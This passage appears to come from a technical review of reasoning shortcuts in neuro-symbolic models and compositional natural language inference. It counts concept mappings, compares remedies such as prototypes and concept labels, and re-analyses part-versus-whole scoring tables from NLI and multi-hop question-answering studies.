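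The survey counts the possible mappings for XOR, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Two pairs of bits lead to each label. A network that reads both bits together can map each pair to either pair with the same label, which allows 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, 15 of them shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, only two mappings remain, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1 throughout.

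### The count for the NLI rule

The NLI composition rule multiplies the sign of the verb part by the sign of the ordinary part, so it works like XOR with zero as a third possible value. The following calculation applies the counting formula to this rule and does not come from the papers cited here.

Let *v* be the true label of the verb part and *n* the true label of the ordinary part, each +1, 0 or −1. Assume the training data cover all nine rows of the composition table.

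| Label of the whole | Pairs (*v*, *n*) with this label | Ways to remap them and keep the label |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (+1, +1), (−1, −1) | 2² = 4 |
| Contradiction | (+1, −1), (−1, +1) | 2² = 4 |
| Neutral | (0, +1), (0, 0), (0, −1), (+1, 0), (−1, 0) | 5⁵ = 3,125 |

A network that reads both parts together can replace each pair with any pair in the same row of this table. There are 4 × 4 × 3,125 = 50,000 mappings that give the right answer for all nine pairs, but only one identifies every pair correctly. Most of the possible variation comes from the neutral label. For example, the network could treat "tries to catch his dog → catches his pet" as if it were "manages to catch his dog → wears a hat" and still answer correctly.

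Suppose the network assigns a value a(*v*) to the verb part and a value b(*n*) to the ordinary part, and neither value depends on the other part. The network fits all nine rows only if a(*v*) × b(*n*) equals *v* × *n* in every row.

1. Since a(+1) × b(+1) = +1, these two reports are either both +1 or both −1. Call their shared value *s*.
2. Since a(+1) × b(−1) = −1 and a(−1) × b(+1) = −1, both b(−1) and a(−1) equal −*s*.
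3. Since a(0) × b(+1) = 0 and a(+1) × b(0) = 0, both a(0) and b(0) equal 0.

The mapping therefore depends only on *s*, and exactly two mappings fit. If *s* is +1, the network has every part right. If *s* is −1, it has flipped both signs. It treats "manages to" as making the embedded sentence false, "fails to" as making it true, and the step from dog to pet as a contradiction. For "manages to catch his dog → catches his pet", it computes (−1) × (−1) = +1 and correctly answers "entailment". It gets every combined answer right even though it has every non-neutral part wrong. Row 9, in which two negatives cancel, can reveal that a model combines the parts by the wrong rule, but it can't reveal this network's errors.

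Directly labelling one non-neutral part is enough to rule out the flipped mapping. If the training data also labels "manages to" as making the embedded sentence true, then a(+1) = +1 and *s* must be +1. An ordinary SNLI pair labelled "entailment" would also work. A label for "tries to" would not help, because both mappings give 0 for it.

The same information is much less useful if the network reads the parts together. Labelling the verb part in all three rows with "manages to" determines the mapping for those rows but leaves 2 × 2 × 5⁴ = 2,500 possible mappings for the other six.

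These counts treat the part labels as certain, although annotators disputed a few of Fu and Frank's verb labels.

### No simple test for a unique solution

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the problem as a puzzle in which the task's rules are constraints and the concepts are unknowns. The system has no shortcuts if the puzzle has exactly one solution. The analysis mostly assumes that each of the network's outputs stands for a different concept.

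In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last digits must sum to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy both constraints, including 0-1-2-3, 0-2-1-3 and 3-1-2-0. No constraint connects the outer pair to the middle pair, so swapping the digits within one pair doesn't affect the other.

A natural test is to take a valid solution and swap two of its values everywhere. If the result also satisfies the constraints, the solution isn't unique. The NLI rule fails this test, because swapping +1 and −1 in both parts leaves every product unchanged. Takemura and colleagues found a counterexample showing that passing the test doesn't guarantee a unique solution, even when the constraints link all the outputs together.

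Their counterexample has three outputs, which should stand for 0, 1 and 2, in that order. Each output must be one more than the output before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two values, as in 1-0-2, breaks a constraint. But shifting all three values by the same amount gives 1-2-0 or 2-0-1, which also satisfy every constraint. Fixing the value of any one output removes both shortcuts.

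Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for a unique solution is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a standard solver took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. Requiring a different concept for each output removed all the shortcuts in two of them. This requirement would not help with the NLI flip, which already gives each sign a different meaning. On two driving tasks with 21 outputs, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 solutions. The researchers gave it only a few invented examples for these tasks, so real training data might leave fewer shortcuts. Their repair method had to fix all 21 outputs on one driving task and failed on the other.

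Unconnected groups could also cause errors in NLI. Suppose the training data combine "manages to" and "fails to" only with sentences about animals, and "remembers to" and "forgets to" only with sentences about food. A network that learns each verb and sentence separately could flip the signs of both the verbs and the sentences in one group but not in the other. The flips would cancel, so all its training answers would be correct, but it would confuse entailment with contradiction when "fails to" came before a sentence about food. Held-out combinations that pair verbs from one group with sentences from the other would expose this mistake, but they would not expose a flip in both groups.

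### Narrowing the possibilities

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested this on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. Without concept labels, their system's F1 score was 71.4% for the car's actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but slightly lowered the action score, to 68.2%. Labels are also expensive, and a guarantee may require them for every combination of concepts, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

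Another remedy is to process the parts separately, as in the NLI calculation. In the 2023 paper, researchers tested this on the sum of two handwritten digits and on XOR with three bits, using training data that covered every combination. They trained 30 nearly perfect models for each of three neuro-symbolic methods. Between 83% and 100% of the models that could process the parts together had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those that processed them separately.

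The result for XOR depends on the number of bits. If one network reads all three bits in the same way, swapping 0 and 1 throughout changes the answer, so training rules out this shortcut. With two bits, the swap would leave the answer unchanged, so training would not rule it out. The same is true of the two signs in NLI. Processing the parts separately also requires a way to separate them. This is easy with two digit images, but a street scene requires an additional system to locate the objects.

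Processing each part separately isn't enough if the training data leave out too many combinations. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network learns to add handwritten digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, with both digits even or both odd. One method scored 99.3% on the sums but only 0.2% on the digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares several remedies on this task. The table shows F1 scores for recognising the digits, in percent.

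| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction: the network must be able to redraw the image from its concepts | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy: the network must use all concepts about equally often | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 in the training data | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Labels and entropy | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
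| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The three columns show methods that differ in how they apply the rule during training. Prototypes were the only remedy that worked reliably for all three. A prototype is a typical example of a concept in the network's internal representation, which the system computes from one or a few labelled images. The network then assigns each new image to the concept with the nearest prototype, so similar-looking images tend to get the same concept.

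The labels alone don't explain the improvement. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained ordinary networks in advance on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies, the three methods scored only 39–55%. However, their guarantee depends on all images of a concept lying closest to the same prototype. Handwritten digits fit this assumption fairly well, but real street scenes may not. On BDD-OIA, 126 labelled images raised concept F1 only from 8% to 16%, and scores varied by about 15 points between runs. (The 2023 paper reports 39.4% without concept labels, so its scores are probably not comparable.) In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score also fell when labels were missing, from 94% with a labelled example of every concept to 65% with one concept unlabelled and 42% with two.

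Prototypes originally required researchers to design a new training objective for each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by listing sets of concepts that would give the correct answer and favouring those that best match the prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, the system recognised 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for a similar method without prototypes. It matched Andolfi and Giunchiglia's approach and took up to 50% less time per pass through the training data.

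Training on several tasks at once can also remove shortcuts, because the same concepts then have to satisfy more than one rule. In another of the 2023 experiments, networks saw only a few digit pairs. They scored almost zero on the digits when they learned sums alone, 38–78% when they learned products alone, and 98–99.8% when they learned both. This method requires a second set of labels, and not every second task removes the shortcut. In the survey's example, asking for the sum and whether the first digit is larger still leaves one. For the NLI rule, a second task helps only if flipping both signs would change its answers.

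If no remedy is practical, researchers can at least find out which concepts are uncertain. They can train several networks until all of them answer well, then compare the concepts each one predicts. A correct NLI network and a flipped one would give the same answer for every whole but different labels for every non-neutral part. If all the networks predict the same concepts, though, they may have learned the same shortcut.

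*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that a single network should ideally divide its probability evenly among concepts that fit the data equally well. Many systems can't do this because they assign each concept's probability independently. In the NLI case, the network would need to give half its probability to (+1, +1) and half to (−1, −1). If each sign independently had a probability of one half, half the total would fall on (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which give the wrong label. To avoid those wrong labels, a network with independent probabilities has to commit to one of the two mappings, with no evidence about which is right.

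### How far this applies to language models

A language model has no fixed rule layer and no named concepts, so the count of two mappings doesn't apply to it. The survey leaves open whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and predicts that the theory will need extending before this can be answered. Takemura and colleagues likewise restrict their results to systems with explicit constraints.

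The closest existing theory concerns systems that learn both the concepts and the rule. According to Marconato and colleagues, these systems can answer correctly even when they get the concepts, the rule, or both wrong, which they call joint reasoning shortcuts. So labelling the concepts is not enough, because a system can recognise every concept and still learn the wrong rule. For example, if row 9 were missing from its training data, a model could label both NLI parts perfectly and still learn a rule that fails when two negatives should cancel.

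Learning the rule also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network processes the two NLI parts separately, trains on all nine rows and learns its own table for combining them. A calculation like the earlier one shows that 36 mappings fit (3! × 3!), differing only in how they name the three verb labels and the three ordinary labels. A language model's internal states have no official names, so a flipped internal code would not be an error in itself. A tester can still ask the model about each part in words, and those answers can be right or wrong.

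A language model is also unlikely to have learned only from composed problems. According to the survey, broad pretraining should work somewhat like concept labels and training on many tasks. A model that has read many stories in which someone "manages to" or "fails to" do something has plenty of evidence about what those verbs mean, so it seems very unlikely to swap their meanings consistently. Occasional mistakes about a part are more plausible. The survey cites findings that models trained on images and text misidentify some basic visual concepts. It also describes work by Stein and colleagues (2025) in which language models wrote both the concepts and a program to solve a task. The models often reached high accuracy even though their concepts did not match the input properly. The survey treats this only as an analogue of reasoning shortcuts, because no fixed rule caused the ambiguity.

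In research on question answering, "reasoning shortcut" instead means skipping a step. The survey's example is a question that asks where in the Orange Free State the person who wrote *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The model is meant to identify the author as J. R. R. Tolkien and then find his birthplace, Bloemfontein. But it could choose Bloemfontein just because the text mentions the Orange Free State nearby, without working out who wrote the book.

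## Scoring the parts and the whole together

In the example of the man and his dog, a tester needs two questions to score the parts and a third to score the whole. If a man tries to catch his dog, does he catch it? If he catches his dog, does he catch his pet? And if he tries to catch his dog, does he catch his pet? The correct labels are neutral, entailment and neutral. A model that answers "neutral" all three times gets the whole right and one part wrong. A tester who asked only the third question would miss that error.

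In their 2024 study, Fu and Frank sorted test items into four groups by these answers.

| | Whole right | Whole wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | both right | parts only |
| At least one part wrong | whole only (the shortcut cell) | neither |

They read "parts only" as a failure to generalise, because the model knows the parts but can't combine them. They read "whole only" as a sign of a shortcut, since a model that needs the parts to find the answer shouldn't succeed without them.

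### Filling in the table

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose parts that make sense as separate questions, and write down the rule that combines them.
2. Keep some combinations of parts out of the training data, but make sure that each part occurs there in other combinations.
3. For every test item, ask about each part and about the whole.
4. Put each item in one of the four cells.
5. Compare the result with what guessing and simple shortcuts would produce.

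The tester has to record the answers item by item, because average scores don't determine how many items fall in each cell. If a model gets both parts right on 90% of the items and the whole right on 50%, anywhere from 0% to 10% of the items could fall in the shortcut cell.

A correct answer to a part may also be luck. With three labels, a model that guesses gets both parts right one time in nine. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in a test of historical facts by asking about each fact in several wordings and counting it as known only if the model was right every time. This removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed a single check.

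To use the table as evidence, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the shares of items in "both right", "parts only", "whole only" and "neither". Two rates show whether success on the whole goes together with success on the parts:

whole right when the parts are right = a / (a + b)

whole right when a part is wrong = c / (c + d)

If the two were unrelated, these rates would be equal, and the shortcut cell would hold a fraction (a + c) × (c + d) of the items.

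The next table shows what some imaginary models would score on composed NLI problems if all nine rows of the composition table were equally common. These figures are calculations from the rule, not published results.

| Imaginary model | Both right (%) | Parts only (%) | Whole only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses all three answers | 3.7 | 7.4 | 29.6 | 59.3 |
| Guesses the parts, then combines its guesses by the rule | 11.1 | 0 | 29.6 | 59.3 |
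| Knows the parts, always answers "neutral" for the whole | 55.6 | 44.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the parts, goes wrong only when two negatives should cancel | 88.9 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same share in the shortcut cell, although one follows the rule perfectly and the other doesn't use it at all. The third model uses the crudest possible shortcut for the whole, but its shortcut cell is empty because it never gets a part wrong. The size of that cell is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on shortcuts.

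### Holding out combinations

Earlier NLI studies held out particular kinds of combination to rule out memorised pairings. Fu and Frank cite work from 2020 by Yanaka and colleagues on quantifiers and replaced predicates, by Geiger and colleagues on word meaning with negation, and by Goodwin and colleagues on quantifiers with negation. In their 2023 benchmark, *SETI*, Fu and Frank tried to cover every way of building a new combination from familiar parts. They used two labels and 30 verbs, half of which imply that the embedded sentence is true, like "realizes", and half of which leave it open, like "hopes".

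| Design | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each part alone | the parts combined |
| 2 | both parts, but only in other combinations | the parts in a new combination |
| 3 | one part alone, the other in a combination | the two combined |

The second and third designs each have an easier version, in which training includes examples of every row of the rule that the test needs, and a harder version, in which training leaves out some of those rows. The harder version of the first design instead changes the sentences around the key words. Fu and Frank fine-tuned six language models from 2018–2020, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In the easier versions of the second and third designs, the models did about as well as on ordinary test data, but in the harder version of the second, all six fell to about 50%.

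That figure has a simple explanation, though Fu and Frank don't give it. The training data paired "realizes" only with entailed sentences and "hopes" only with non-entailed ones, so a model could get every training item right using only the verb or only the ordinary inference. The test switched the pairings. A model that used only the verb would be right after "hopes" and wrong after "realizes", and a model that used only the ordinary inference would do the reverse. If the two halves of the test are about equal in size, both models would score about 50%. But the correct label for every test item is "non-entailment", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

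The models scored 100% on one harder version of the third design without having to combine anything. In the training data, "hopes" and similar verbs appeared only with the label "non-entailment", which was also the correct label for every test item. A cue in a single part can therefore produce a high score on held-out combinations as well as a low one.

The models learned missing rows of the rule quickly. In the second design, most models improved dramatically with two extra examples, one for each missing row. In the third, one example was enough for most models, though BERT needed more. A failure on a missing row is therefore not good evidence that a model can't learn to combine the parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026), which studies other language tasks, requires that training include both the parts and the rules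 that the test uses.

### The nine-fold test

In their 2024 study, Fu and Frank used three labels and the nine-row composition table. Of their 21 verbs, eight work like "manage", eight like "try" and five like "fail". Of the 2,130 ordinary inferences, all from SICK, 747 are entailments, 693 are neutral and 690 are contradictions.

Fu and Frank ran the experiment nine times, each time removing one row of the table from the composed training items and testing the model on that row. They call each run a fold. The parts of the missing row still appear in other rows. All items in a test set share the same type of combination and the same correct label.

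The model was RoBERTa-large, with three classifiers on top of one shared network. One classifier labelled the verb part, one labelled the ordinary part and one labelled the whole. Training used the correct labels for all three. The classifier for the whole did not receive the answers of the other two, so the model did not have to work out the whole from the parts.

Fu and Frank compared three ways of training:

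- **Standard training** mixes all the training items in random order.
- **Sequential training** has two stages with 3,200 items each. The first presents many verbs with few ordinary inferences, and the second presents many ordinary inferences with few verbs. The model can't return to the first stage's items.
- **Replay** is sequential training in which the model keeps 100 items from the first stage and practises them again during the second.

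The results are averages over the nine folds.

| Training | Both right (%) | Parts only (%) | Whole only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.05 | 52.41 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Sequential | 37.98 | 46.71 | 1.42 | 13.89 |
| Replay | 44.33 | 54.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Fu and Frank conclude that shortcuts are scarce because the "whole only" figure is small under standard training. They see the main problem as the model's failure to combine parts it recognises, which occurs in about half of all cases (the "parts only" column). They contrast this with the two human annotators who checked 200 items. The annotators disagreed with the intended label for the whole in 25 cases, and about nine in ten of those disagreements followed from a different answer to a part.

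Sequential training made the model forget, with accuracy on the verb part falling from 100% after the first stage to 80.7% after the second. Replay brought this back to 99.9%, but accuracy on the whole problem rose only from 39.4% to 44.9%, still below the 46.7% of standard training. Training on the ordinary inferences first and the verbs second gave slightly worse results.

These accuracies for the parts don't match the four-way table exactly, because Fu and Frank measured them on different items. Under standard training, the model got both parts right 94.4% of the time on inferences it had not seen, and 98.5% of the time (46.05 + 52.41) in the table, which uses the parts of the composed test items. The model had seen those parts during training. For sequential training, the corresponding figures are 76.3% and 84.7%. The table's figures are the relevant ones here, because the table is meant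 to show whether a model can combine parts it has already learned.

### Does success on the whole depend on the parts?

The low figure in the shortcut cell under standard training is weaker evidence than Fu and Frank suggest. An item can be in that cell only if the model gets a part wrong, which happened for 1.54% of the items, so the cell could not have been larger than that even if the model had found every answer to the whole by a shortcut. Training included the correct labels for the parts, so we would expect few errors on them.

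The two conditional rates take this limit into account. They are not in Fu and Frank's paper but follow from its figures.

| Training | Whole right when the parts are right (%) | Whole right when a part is wrong (%) | Shortcut cell expected if unrelated (%) | Actual shortcut cell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.8 | 40.3 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Sequential | 44.8 | 9.3 | 6.03 | 1.42 |
| Replay | 44.9 | 43.4 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

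Under standard training, the model got the whole right almost as often when it got a part wrong as when it got both parts right. If it had worked out the whole by applying the rule to the parts, it would have got the whole right every time it got both parts right.

The second rate would not be zero even then, because a mistake about the ordinary part has no effect after a verb like "tries". *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own combined answers, calls such errors masked. If a model applied the rule perfectly to its own answers about the parts, and its errors were spread evenly over the nine folds, a third of them would be masked. So the 40.3% isn't unusual in itself, but the 46.8% is far too low for a model that follows the rule.

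Under sequential training, errors on the parts increased tenfold, from 1.54% to 15.31% of the items, so many more items could land in the shortcut cell. That cell's growth from 0.62% to 1.42% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model used more shortcuts. Among items with a part wrong, the success rate on the whole fell to 9.3%. Here, mistakes on a part and mistakes on the whole do go together. The model may have used the parts to answer the whole, or forgetting may have damaged both abilities at once, for the same verbs. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect shortcuts in this kind of training. It reports that BERT learned a shortcut on a synthetic reasoning task and that such shortcuts can make later learning harder.

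### How uncertain are the rates?

Fu and Frank ran each experiment three times but give no measure of spread for the four cells. Under standard training, the model gets a part wrong on about 690 of the 44,730 items in the full test data, and roughly 280 of these fall in the shortcut cell. If the 690 items were independent, the 95% interval around 40.3% would run from about 37% to 44%.

But the 690 items are not independent. The model labelled nearly every verb correctly, so almost all the errors must concern the ordinary inferences, and each of those appears with all 21 verbs. As few as 33 misjudged sentence pairs could therefore account for all 690 items. With 33 independent cases, the interval would be about 25% to 57%. The correct interval probably lies between this one and the one that treats all the items as independent, since a separately trained model judged each fold. The 6.5-point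 difference between the two rates could easily be chance, and the data don't rule out a modest dependence on the parts.

The sequential figures have a similar weakness. The forgotten part is the verb, and there are only 21 verbs, so a few misjudged verbs could produce thousands of errors. The gap between 44.8% and 9.3% is large, but a test with more verbs would better show whether it holds generally.

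The averages may also mix very different folds. Under standard training, the model got the whole right in 86% of cases with verbs like "tries" but only 19% with verbs like "fails". A success rate of 40.3% would therefore be surprisingly low if most errors on the parts occurred with "tries", which would suggest that the parts do matter, but surprisingly high if most occurred with "fails". A separate four-way table for each fold, with the number of items in each cell, would show where the errors occurred, and anyone who repeats the experiment should report one.

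### What "both right" can hide

Fu and Frank report accuracy on the whole item for each fold under standard training. The table below adds the labels that each kind of part had in the other composed training items. These labels follow from the composition rule.

| Held-out combination | Correct label | Other labels seen with this kind of verb | Other labels seen with this kind of ordinary part | Accuracy (%) |
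|---|---|---|---|---|
| manages + entailment | entailment | neutral, contradiction | neutral, contradiction | 19.5 |
| manages + neutral | neutral | entailment, contradiction | neutral | 73.9 |
| manages + contradiction | contradiction | entailment, neutral | neutral, entailment | 13.9 |
| tries + entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment, contradiction | 100 |
| tries + neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | 100 |
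| tries + contradiction | neutral | neutral | entailment, contradiction | 57.2 |
| fails + entailment | contradiction | neutral, entailment | entailment, neutral | 14.0 |
| fails + neutral | neutral | entailment, contradiction | neutral | 26.5 |
| fails + contradiction | entailment | contradiction, neutral | contradiction, neutral | 15.0 |

RoBERTa averaged 46.7% over the nine folds, worse than the 55.6% it would have averaged by always answering "neutral". Weighting the folds by size still leaves RoBERTa behind, at about 50.7% compared with 58.2% for the constant answer.

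About 85% of RoBERTa's correct answers came from the five folds where the label is neutral. In each of these folds, at least one of the two parts had occurred only with the label "neutral" in the composed training items. A model could, for instance, answer "neutral" from the verb "tries" alone. Since RoBERTa also got nearly all the parts right, most of these answers fell in the "both right" cell. That cell can therefore contain many answers reached by a shortcut.

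RoBERTa did not follow even this simple pattern consistently. It got only 57.2% right for "tries" with a contradiction and 26.5% for "fails" with a neutral pair. Something in the contradictory sentences or the negative verbs evidently led it to predict other labels.

In the other four folds, RoBERTa averaged 15.6%, less than half the accuracy expected from guessing among three labels. The last table suggests why. When "manages" with an entailment is held out, no composed training item that contains either a verb like "manages" or an ordinary entailment is labelled "entailment". All the associations the model has learned between these parts and the labels therefore favour the two wrong answers. The same is true of the other three folds.

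Fu and Liu found a similar tendency in larger models, on tasks such as turning commands into sequences of actions. When models trained to imitate correct outputs failed on a new combination, they often reproduced a pattern from training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final output, reduced this tendency, but the gains were mostly small. The largest gain raised Llama 3.1 8B from 11.9% to 23.4% on sequences longer than those in its training data.

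The four difficult folds test a row of the rule that the model has never seen, which could seem unfair, but the remaining rows contain a usable pattern. After "manages", the whole always has the same label as the ordinary part, and a learner who had seen this for neutral pairs and contradictions could extend it to entailments. After "fails", the label is reversed. RoBERTa didn't extend either pattern reliably, although the *SETI* results suggest that a few examples of the missing row might have been enough to teach it. The low scores are good evidence that RoBERTa had not learned the general rule, but not that it couldn't learn it.

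### Checking for pretraining and size

RoBERTa had already been trained on a large amount of text, which may have included some of the held-out combinations. Fu and Frank tested for this by replacing the important words with invented ones. "Manage" became "blicke", "dog" became "ozf" and "pet" became "yqj", while the correct labels stayed the same. The invented vocabulary covered 813 of the 2,130 ordinary inferences.

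| Model and data, standard training | Both parts right, unseen inferences (%) | Whole right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, real words (same 813 inferences) | 92.9 | 46.2 |
| RoBERTa, invented words | 81.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, full data | 95.2 | 49.5 |

The model did worse with invented words, but sequential training still lowered its accuracy on the whole, by 2.7 or 5.4 points depending on the order of the stages. Fu and Frank conclude that pretraining does not affect their results. This is reasonable for the comparison between training methods, but the scores themselves fell by several points, so familiarity with the real words probably helped somewhat, if only by making the parts easier to learn.

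Llama 2, released in 2023, has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, but it scored only 2.8 points higher on the whole problem. It too scored below the 55.6% that always answering "neutral" would get.

Another way to find new combinations is to look for phrases that never occur in a large body of text, such as "counterfeit scarf". Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked language models whether, for example, artificial intelligence is still intelligence. The largest models they tested could draw human-like inferences about unseen pairs of adjectives and nouns. But a correct answer about a new pair doesn't always require combining two meanings. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) found that analogy with familiar pairs led to the same inferences as composition in many cases, but not all. A correct answer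 about a held-out combination is therefore stronger evidence of composition if no similar combination in the training data has the same answer.

### Parts and wholes in later NLI studies

Later studies have applied the idea to ordinary NLI items, whose parts nobody designed in advance. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) used a language model to split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test items into simple facts. For example, "Two men cut grass by hand" includes the facts that there are two people, that they are men and that they cut the grass by hand. Srikanth and Rudinger then had six language models label both the original pairs and the separate facts.

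The rule for combining these parts differs from the rule for verbs. The premise entails the hypothesis only if it entails every fact, and contradicts the hypothesis if it contradicts at least one fact. Otherwise, the pair is neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger checked whether a model's labels for the facts were consistent with its label for the whole hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger had no correct labels for the facts, so their results can't fill the four-way table exactly. But when a model gets the whole right and its labels for the facts don't fit that answer, at least one of those labels must be wrong, provided the rule holds for the item. The share of such items is therefore a lower limit for the shortcut cell. The second and third columns below come from multiplying their percentages.

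| Model | Whole right (%) | Whole right, but the parts don't fit (%) | Whole wrong, but the parts fit (%) | Accuracy of labels computed from the parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 11.9 | 6.1 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 11.9 | 8.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 16.1 | 8.4 | 74.9 |

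These shares, 9–16%, are far higher than the 0.62% for RoBERTa. One reason is that Srikanth and Rudinger did not train the models on the parts. Another is that some of the generated facts are odd, such as "There is a method of cutting grass", and a model may mislabel them without misunderstanding the original sentence.

The last column shows how accurate each model would have been if it had applied the rule to its own labels for the facts. All six models were 2–9 points more accurate when they answered the whole directly, so their direct answers can't simply be the result of applying the rule to those labels. They may have used a shortcut, or they may have understood the full sentence better than its awkward fragments.

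How a tester splits the sentences also affects the table. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, split SNLI's test hypotheses with a program trained for the task and found only one fact in 89.2% of them. For these items, the part and the whole are practically the same question, so the "parts only" and "whole only" cells will be almost empty whatever the model does. Among four NLI models, labels computed from the parts were 0.6–0.8 points less accurate than direct answers. If all of this loss occurred in the 1,057 hypotheses with more than one fact, it would be about 6–7 points on those items. A tester should therefore leave out single-fact items before computing the conditional rates.

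Newer models still fail to combine parts they know, though less often if they reason first. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested two-step problems, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined problems for which it got every step right separately, and the reasoning model o4-mini failed 18%. The corresponding rate for RoBERTa under Fu and Frank's standard training is 53%, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

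Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside a smaller model, Llama 3 3B, in cases where it got both the steps and the combination right. For some tasks, such as finding the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one, they could detect the intermediate answer before the final one. For others, such as finding the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. Their method might miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in another form. Still, this is direct evidence that an answer in the "both right" cell doesn't guarantee that the model went through the parts.

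Small samples remain a problem in this research. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B had no failures in 17 cases where it had to combine two facts it reliably knew, whereas DeepHermes-3, a model trained to imitate written reasoning, failed in 47% of 19 such cases. The 95% interval for Qwen3-8B's failure rate extends to about 20%, so the model might fail fairly often on a larger test. The difference between the two models is too large to be plausibly due to chance, which readers can check because Yu and colleagues give the number of cases behind each rate.

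## Interpreting a correct answer with a failed part

A shortcut is only one possible reason for an item to fall in the shortcut cell, where the whole is right and a part is wrong. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) gives an example from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that should require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promo for the film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A reader has to identify the film, *End of Days*, and then find the year, 1999. One system answered 1999, but when the researchers asked it only for the film, it answered *True Lies*.

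The system may have matched the band's name to a nearby year without using the film. A tester should rule out the other explanations before calling this a shortcut.

| Why the whole is right and a part wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model used a shortcut | Change the item so that the shortcut gives a different answer |
| The model guessed the whole | Ask again in other wordings, and work out how often guessing would succeed |
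| The scorer rejected a correct answer to the part | Read the rejected answers, or score them again by a looser rule |
| The sub-question is unclear or oddly worded | Have people answer it, and put it to the model in several wordings |
| The label of the part is wrong | Have people label the part again without seeing the old label |
| A valid route to the answer skips the part | Withhold the evidence for that part and see whether people can still justify the answer |

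Some errors are also masked, as mistakes about the ordinary part are after "tries".

### Two-step questions in 2020

Tang and colleagues took 1,000 HotpotQA questions that connect two paragraphs through a shared name, such as the film title *End of Days*. A program split each question into two sub-questions. The first asks for the shared name, and the second supplies it and has the same answer as the whole question. An annotator corrected the sub-questions and dropped items that had a wrong answer or needed only one step. Three of the best systems of the time, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, then answered the whole question and both sub-questions, using the two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

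Three answers, each right or wrong, give eight outcome classes. The table shows the percentage of items in each class, first under strict scoring and then under looser scoring.

| Whole | First step | Second step | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0 / 36.3 | 31.3 / 47.4 | 26.7 / 40.9 |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7 / 11.9 | 7.2 / 8.5 | 5.8 / 6.1 |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9 / 16.4 | 19.1 / 17.2 | 17.8 / 16.5 |
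| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5 / 6.5 | 5.5 / 3.9 | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| wrong | right | right | 4.9 / 4.2 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 4.5 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 17.0 / 12.1 | 18.6 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 15.2 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3.5 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 1.9 | 5.9 / 5.6 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16.5 / 9.5 | 11.9 / 6.0 | 14.8 / 7.8 |

The second, third and fourth rows make up the shortcut cell. Under strict scoring, they account for 60.4% of DFGN's correct answers to whole questions, 50.4% of DecompRC's and 49.8% of CogQA's. Tang and colleagues concluded that the systems answered complex questions without going through the intended steps.

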